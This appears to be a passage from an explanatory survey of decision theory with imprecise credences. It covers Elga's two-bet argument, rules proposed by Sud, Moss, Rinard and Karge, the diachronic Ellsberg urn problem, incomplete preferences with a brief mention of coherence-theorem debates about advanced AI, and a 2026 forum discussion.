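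At the first offer, three series are admissible: accepting both bets, accepting only A, and accepting only B. The agent knows that she will consider B by itself when it is offered, and will be free to accept or refuse it. If she refuses A, she may end up refusing both bets, which is inadmissible. If she accepts A, the result will be admissible whether or not she accepts B. So she must accept A, and may then accept or refuse B. Sally may refuse B in both of her situations, because her earlier choice doesn't matter under the rule. Unlike maximin, the rule also leaves her free to accept or refuse any single bet on which her functions disagree.

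Sud proves that the rule never leads to an inadmissible series when an agent faces a finite number of bets on one proposition, with two options each time. The proof also shows that the agent behaves as if she had the sharp credence that would make her indifferent to the last bet on which her credence functions disagree. In Elga's case that bet is B and the credence is 2/5, which makes A worth $5, so she must accept A. If the bookmaker offered B first, the credence would be 3/5, and she would have to accept B instead. Sud does not mind this dependence on order, but the order is no evidence about H, so it is hard to see why it should matter to the agent.

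Tom Dougherty raised another difficult case for Sud. Annie has a twin, Anjali, who has the same credences and cares only about how much money Annie receives. Annie answers the first offer and Anjali the second, but Annie wins or loses the money on both bets. Sud's rule now permits Annie to refuse A, because the choice about B is no longer hers, even though the money at stake is the same. Sud replies that it matters who is choosing, since the twins would not intuitively seem irrational if each refused a bet. That may be so, but Sud has to give up the principle Elga relied on in his argument about Sally, that rationality cannot require different things of someone when nothing she cares about differs.

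The rule fails when the agent has more than two options at a time, as Sud shows with a game-show example. A contestant whose credence in H runs from 0 to 1 picks one of Doors 1 to 3, and later one of Doors 4 to 6. He receives the sum of what is behind the two doors.

| Door | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 | $5 |
| 2 | $5 | $10 |
| 3 | $8 | $7 |
| 4 | $4 | −$4 |
| 5 | −$4 | $4 |
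| 6 | $2 | $2 |

Each of the last three doors is best on some function, so he may pick any of them. If he starts with Door 1, he may add Door 5 and receive $5 or $9, when Doors 2 and 6 would have paid $7 or $12. If he starts with Door 2, he may add Door 4 and receive $9 or $6, when Doors 1 and 6 would have paid $11 or $7. If he starts with Door 3, he may add Door 5 and receive $4 or $11, which is again less than Doors 2 and 6 would have paid. So whichever door he picks first, he may end up with a pair that pays less than another pair in either case. Sud concludes that replacing the two bets with a case like this one can repair Elga's argument.

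### Identifying with one function

The contestant would avoid all of these bad pairs if he used the same credence function to choose both doors. In Sarah Moss's theory, agents do something like this. As Bradley describes it, an agent with imprecise credences "identifies with" one function in her set and uses it to maximise expected utility. No function gives both refusals a higher expected utility than accepting, so she never refuses both bets as long as she identifies with the same function throughout.

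The agent may come to identify with a different credence function, but Moss thinks this happens rarely, and little time passes between Elga's two offers. Moss argues that in some similar cases refusing both bets would not seem irrational, because the agent has genuinely changed her mind, typically after a good deal of time or some psychological effort. Mahtani finds this persuasive but notes that Elga's case lacks these features, so even Moss would call an agent who refused both of Elga's bets irrational.

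Moss's theory differs from NARROW because the agent's credal set stays as wide as before. But it is hard to say how this agent differs in practice from someone with a sharp credence. Cian Dorr, whom Sud quotes, raises this problem for any rule that always picks out one function to act on. Moss can answer that her agent could identify with another function tomorrow without any new evidence. Between such changes, though, the two agents would bet exactly the same way.

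### Unstable betting

Mahtani criticizes the replies that rely on prediction. Suppose someone's credence that it will rain in London on a distant date runs from 0.1 to 0.8, and a bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. She will reliably buy the ticket for less than 10 cents and reliably refuse it for more than 80. At 45 cents she wavers. She may toss a coin or go by a passing feeling, and could easily have decided the other way with the same evidence and preferences. Mahtani compares her to someone who has to say whether a large jar, seen only briefly, contains at least 150 sweets.

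Even she finds it hard to predict her choices at such prices. Accepting Bet B after refusing A amounts to buying 25 of these tickets at 40 cents each, which is well inside her range. When the bookmaker offers A, she therefore can't tell what she will do about B, which means she can't use maximin to look ahead. Nor can she answer Elga with maximax or any other rule that depends on predicting her second choice.

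Mahtani turns this into a stricter test. A rule must make it irrational to refuse both of Elga's bets, and must also allow for the unstable betting that is typical of people with imprecise credences. The midpoint rule fails because it makes all betting stable. NARROW fails if betting is also unstable over time. Suppose someone buys a ticket on rain for 51 cents on a whim, and the bookmaker cancels the sale five minutes later. NARROW has already removed every function that gives rain a probability below 0.51, so the buyer would now have to accept a ticket offered at 50 cents. Mahtani thinks the buyer could reasonably refuse it.

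This five-minute case is also somewhat difficult for Moss, who expects people to change their minds less easily. Sud's rule does better, because the agent accepts A precisely when she cannot tell what she will do about B. Rinard's rule doesn't involve prediction either, and its verdicts seem to be the ones the stricter test requires.

The argument's force against maximin depends on why one believes in imprecise credences. Mahtani asks what reason we would have to deny that someone has sharp credences if her betting were perfectly stable. But Joyce's reason was that thin evidence does not support a single number, which has nothing to do with whether someone's betting is stable. An agent who always pays at most $10 for the ticket on H and at most $20 for the ticket against it is perfectly stable, yet no sharp credence explains both prices. Mahtani allows for exceptions, such as someone who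 arbitrarily adopts a fixed policy for cases her evidence leaves open. The argument is therefore stronger against maximin as an account of how ordinary people avoid refusing both bets than as an account of how an ideal agent could.

Mahtani leaves open one reply, which relies on PLAN and SEQUENCE. Their defenders can say that betting is normally unstable, but that some series of choices call for a plan or count as a single sequence. Elga's two bets would be such a series, and the cancelled ticket would not. These defenders would still have to answer Elga's argument about Sally.

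Elga's own view does no better on Mahtani's test. If people with sharp credences can still bet unstably, then sharp credences do not explain why refusing both bets would be irrational. If they cannot, then nearly everyone is irrational, because nearly everyone wavers over some range of prices. Elga could reply that people merely fall short of an ideal. Mahtani answers that refusing both bets is stupid in the everyday sense, and that an ideal hardly anyone meets cannot explain why ordinary people would not refuse both.

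## A second test and what it means for models of rational agents

Many people find it reasonable to prefer bets whose odds they know to bets whose odds they don't. Bradley argues that Rinard's, Sud's and Moss's rules wrongly fail to support this preference, for the same reason that they keep an agent from refusing both of Elga's bets.

### The urn with ninety marbles

Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known example of this preference in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone chooses between betting that a marble drawn from the urn is red and betting that it is blue. She then chooses between betting that the marble is not blue and betting that it is not red. Many people choose red and then not-red. They know that these bets have a 1/3 and a 2/3 chance of winning, while the chance of blue could be anything from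 0 to 2/3. Preferring known chances is called ambiguity aversion.

Bradley turns this into a sequence with two draws, the diachronic Ellsberg problem. The first draw decides the first bet, the marble goes back into the urn, and the second draw decides the second bet. The agent makes both choices before she sees either marble. She is neutral about risk, so only expected values matter to her. Bradley's prizes are one unit of utility each, but prizes of $90 make the sums easier. For any function in her credal set, let n be the expected number of blue marbles, which can be anything from 0 to 60. The four bets are then worth:

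Red: $30

Blue: $n

Not-blue: $(90 − n)

Not-red: $60

Red is better than blue if n is below 30, and not-red is better than not-blue if n is above 30, so no credence function makes both red and not-red strictly better than their alternatives. An agent with a sharp credence therefore cannot prefer both, and neither can Moss's agent while she identifies with one function. She could switch functions between the choices, but a stable preference for known odds would require her to switch systematically, which Moss rules out. Bradley concludes that Rinard's rule makes the pair of choices determinately impermissible and that Sud's rule forbids it.

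The function with n = 30 complicates the test because the bets tie in both choices, so choosing red and then not-red is permissible on it. Rinard's rule, applied strictly, therefore makes the pair only indeterminate, and Sud's rule allows it. Bradley replies that indifference differs from a preference for known odds, and that raising the blue prize slightly shows the difference. Someone who dislikes unknown odds would still choose red, but if the blue prize is $100, the blue bet is worth more than $30 whenever n exceeds 27.

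| Expected number of blue marbles | Best first choice | Best second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 27 | Red | Not-blue |
| Between 27 and 30 | Blue | Not-blue |
| Above 30 | Blue | Not-red |

Red followed by not-red is no longer best on any function, even as a tie, so Rinard's rule makes it determinately impermissible. Sud's rule requires the agent to start with blue, because if she started with red, she might then add not-red. The table has the same structure as the one for Elga's bets.

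### Does maximin do better?

According to Bradley, maximin passes both tests. If the agent considers each choice by itself, maximin requires the ambiguity-averse bets. The lowest expected value is $30 for red versus $0 for blue, and $60 for not-red versus $30 for not-blue. Maximin would require red even if the blue prize were a million dollars, because there may be no blue marbles. But it passes Elga's test only if the agent looks ahead.

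Bradley holds that looking ahead makes no difference with the urn. It does make a difference if she judges the position she would end up in, as she did with Elga's bets. These are the lowest expected totals:

| First choice | If she then chooses not-blue | If she then chooses not-red | What maximin requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $60 | $90 | Not-red |
| Blue | $90 | $60 | Not-blue |

Each extra blue marble adds a dollar to the value of the blue bet and takes a dollar from the not-blue bet, so together they are worth $90 on every function. Both first choices lead to $90, so she may make either. If the blue prize rises to $100, taking blue and then not-blue is worth 90 + n/9 dollars. If she knows that at least one marble is blue, this is more than $90 on every function, so she has to start with blue. Look-ahead maximin then forbids the ambiguity-averse pair, just as Rinard's rule does.

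In the table below, p is the probability of H in Elga's case, and the last two columns concern choosing red and then not-red.

| Rule | Refusing both of Elga's bets | All prizes $90 | Blue prize $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp expected utility | Forbidden: needs p ≥ 0.6 and p ≤ 0.4 | Allowed only if n = 30 | Forbidden: needs n ≤ 27 and n ≥ 30 |
| Permissive rule, one choice at a time | Allowed: p = 0.7, then p = 0.2 | Allowed: n = 20, then n = 40 | Allowed: n = 20, then n = 40 |
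| Maximin with look-ahead | Forbidden: $0 against $5 | Allowed: $90 either way | Forbidden if at least one marble is blue |
| Rinard | Determinately impermissible: $5 worse on every function | Indeterminate: ties at n = 30 | Determinately impermissible |
| Sud | Forbidden: must accept A | Allowed: ties at n = 30 | Forbidden: must start with blue |
| Moss | Forbidden unless she switches functions | Allowed if she identifies with n = 30 or switches | Forbidden unless she switches functions |

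Only the permissive rule clearly allows the ambiguity-averse pair in both versions, and it fails Elga's test. It also allows the opposite pair, blue and then not-blue. Steele (2007), in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*, similarly argues that models with indeterminate beliefs can make Ellsberg's choices permissible, but need something more to explain why anyone would definitely prefer them.

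### Replies to Bradley

Karge replies to Bradley with a new rule, under which each function in the credal set has one vote, cast for the option with the highest expected utility. In Elga's case, 71 per cent of the votes are for accepting A and 57 per cent are for accepting B, so the agent accepts both. With the urn, the votes divide equally between red and blue, and again between not-blue and not-red. Neither vote produces a majority, so the status of the ambiguity-averse pair is indeterminate. Karge thinks this is right, because no sharp credence favours the pair but people who seem rational choose it.

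The equal division depends on there being exactly 90 marbles. With 91 marbles, 30 of them red, n could be as high as 61, and a narrow majority would favour blue. Bradley had already observed that people's preference for known odds doesn't seem to depend on such details. Raising the blue prize to $100 also produces a 55 per cent majority for blue. When there are two options and the credences are spread evenly over a range, a majority vote gives the same answer as the midpoint of the range. Karge's rule therefore sets exact prices, which is the fault Elga found in the midpoint rule.

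Bradley suggests another possible defence and leaves others to develop it. Elga's bets both depend on whether H is true, whereas the urn bets depend on separate draws, and the ambiguity-averse choices seem more reasonable when the draws are separate. Suppose a single draw decided both urn bets, and the blue and not-blue prizes were both $100. Betting on red and not-red would then guarantee $90, while betting on blue and not-blue would guarantee $100. Choosing red and not-red would be the same mistake as refusing both of Elga's bets. With two draws, red and not-red might pay $180 in total while blue and not-blue pay nothing.

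However, separate draws do not help an agent who is neutral about risk, because the expected values are the same as for one draw. The defence works better with separate urns. If the agent knows nothing about how their contents are related, her credal set can include a function on which the expected number of blue marbles is 20 in the first urn and 40 in the second. On this function, red and not-red each have a higher expected value than the alternative, even with a blue prize of $100, so Rinard's rule no longer rules out choosing both. Look-ahead maximin requires choosing both, because blue and not-blue no longer hedge each other. Bradley's objection to Rinard therefore depends on both draws coming from the same urn, where every function gives blue the same probability each time.

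One could also deny that ambiguity aversion is rational. Bradley has no decisive argument against this, but finds it somewhat self-defeating, since philosophers often use Ellsberg's problem to argue for imprecise credences, and many reasons for calling ambiguity aversion irrational are also reasons for rejecting imprecise credences. This is a concern for people who adopted credal sets to explain Ellsberg's choices, but much less so for Joyce, who argued for them from cases where evidence is thin.

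People's choices in experiments do not settle whether ambiguity aversion is rational. Bradley cites work by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve that found less ambiguity aversion than researchers often report, and even a universal preference could be a mistake. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009), Nehring agrees with critics that existing models do not show Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to ambiguity. Nehring proposes that a rational agent should aim for robust choices, which is different from avoiding ambiguity, and that such choices can legitimately vary with context.

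The second test doesn't support Elga's own view, because no rule for sharp credences passes it either. It also seems weaker than the first test. With a blue prize of $100 and at least one blue marble, choosing red and then not-red is worth less than choosing blue and then not-blue on every credence function, so there is a good reason to forbid the first pair of choices.

### Incomplete preferences

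An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Maximin gives her complete preferences, because it assigns each option a single number. Bradley considers this a deeper problem than maximin's treatment of free evidence. One reason for introducing imprecise credences was to describe agents who suspend judgement between options, and agents who follow maximin never do so.

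Elga's bets alone do not require complete preferences. An agent only has to avoid refusing both bets, which is one of four possible outcomes, and she can do that without acting on any particular credence function. For example, she could accept A on a whim and toss a coin to decide on B.

That freedom shrinks when one considers all the decisions she might face. Suppose the bookmaker tosses a fair coin to decide whether to offer her A or B, and makes no other offer. Refusing whichever bet she is offered is worth nothing. Accepting whichever bet she is offered is worth half of 15 − 25p plus half of 25p − 10, which is $2.50 whatever p is. The policy of refusing is therefore bad on every function, even though she will never have the chance to refuse both bets.

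Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) prove a much more general result in *Choosing How to Choose*. They consider "picking strategies", which specify a choice for every decision an agent might face, and ask which strategies a decision rule permits. The permissive rule permits a strategy only if it almost surely maximises expected utility on some single probability function. This rules out using different functions for different decisions, and often rules out choosing at random among permissible options. Rinard's rule makes an option determinately impermissible exactly when the permissive rule forbids it, so it rules out the same strategies. The result also holds for the weaker rule of maximality, provided the agent has precise credences about which decisions she will face and these cover a broad enough range.

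Maximin fares worse, as the coin example shows. Before the toss, it requires the agent to adopt the policy of accepting either bet, because that policy has the highest guaranteed expected value, $2.50. After the toss, it requires her to refuse whichever bet she gets. Pettigrew and colleagues argue that no correct decision rule can undermine itself in this way.

They suggest that an agent who follows the permissive rule should choose one function from her credal set and use it for every decision. They leave open how this would differ from allowing several sharp credences on the same evidence, which Elga's thesis already permits. If there is no difference, her credal set describes her evidence but plays no further part in her choices.

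A defender of imprecise credences can reply that the agent never chooses a policy. She meets the decisions one at a time, and once the bookmaker has offered her A, the $2.50 policy is no longer an option. Elga's premise faced the same reply, but the reply is more persuasive here, because in Elga's case the agent actually ends up refusing both bets. Bradley also mentions Brian Hedden's view that an agent isn't necessarily irrational if she foresees that her choices will lead to a worse overall result.

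Similar arguments appear in work on advanced AI. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues that, contrary to a common claim, no theorem shows that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a strategy that is worse than another available one. Money-pump arguments, which describe trades that would leave an agent with irregular preferences worse off, need further assumptions, and Thornley thinks a crucial one in the argument for complete preferences is probably false. Doody, by contrast, accepts in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that agents with incomplete preferences are vulnerable to money pumps. One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* found completeness a reasonable assumption and asked for a realistic example of a highly capable, useful system without it.

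### The 2026 forum exchange

Whether to act on one probability function also matters to people deciding which causes to support. In July 2026, Vasco Grilo posted Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible. One argument uses imprecise probabilities to conclude that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action to another. Grilo agrees with Elga and so is not concerned by this argument.

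Michael St Jules replied that the agent should accept Bet A because that removes any chance of refusing both bets. Grilo objected that imprecise credences are supposed to leave her free to refuse A. St Jules answered that they do when A is the only bet on offer, but need not when she knows B is coming. St Jules's position is close to Sud's rule and also depends on the order of the bets.

Evan LaForge argued that knowing about B turns the agent's two decisions into one choice among four options, and that she can rule out refusing both bets. If she decides to accept only B, she will not change her mind after refusing A, because she has learned nothing new. LaForge acknowledged that this is close to SEQUENCE. It also resembles PLAN, because if her credences do not rank accepting B above refusing it, only her earlier decision commits her to accepting it. Elga's argument about Sally therefore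 applies.

Jim Buhler asked what happens when one project has enormous but indeterminate expected value and another seems modestly good. Suppose the first project's expected value runs from −1,000 to 1,010 across the credal set, and the second's is 1 on every credence function in the set. Someone who goes by the midpoint of each range values the first at 5 and funds it. Under maximin she funds the second, and under Rinard's rule it is indeterminate whether she may fund either. Buhler leaned towards the second project but allowed that the two might be incomparable. Grilo replied that the choice would be close to arbitrary with sharp credences too, and that the priority should be research to reduce the uncertainty.
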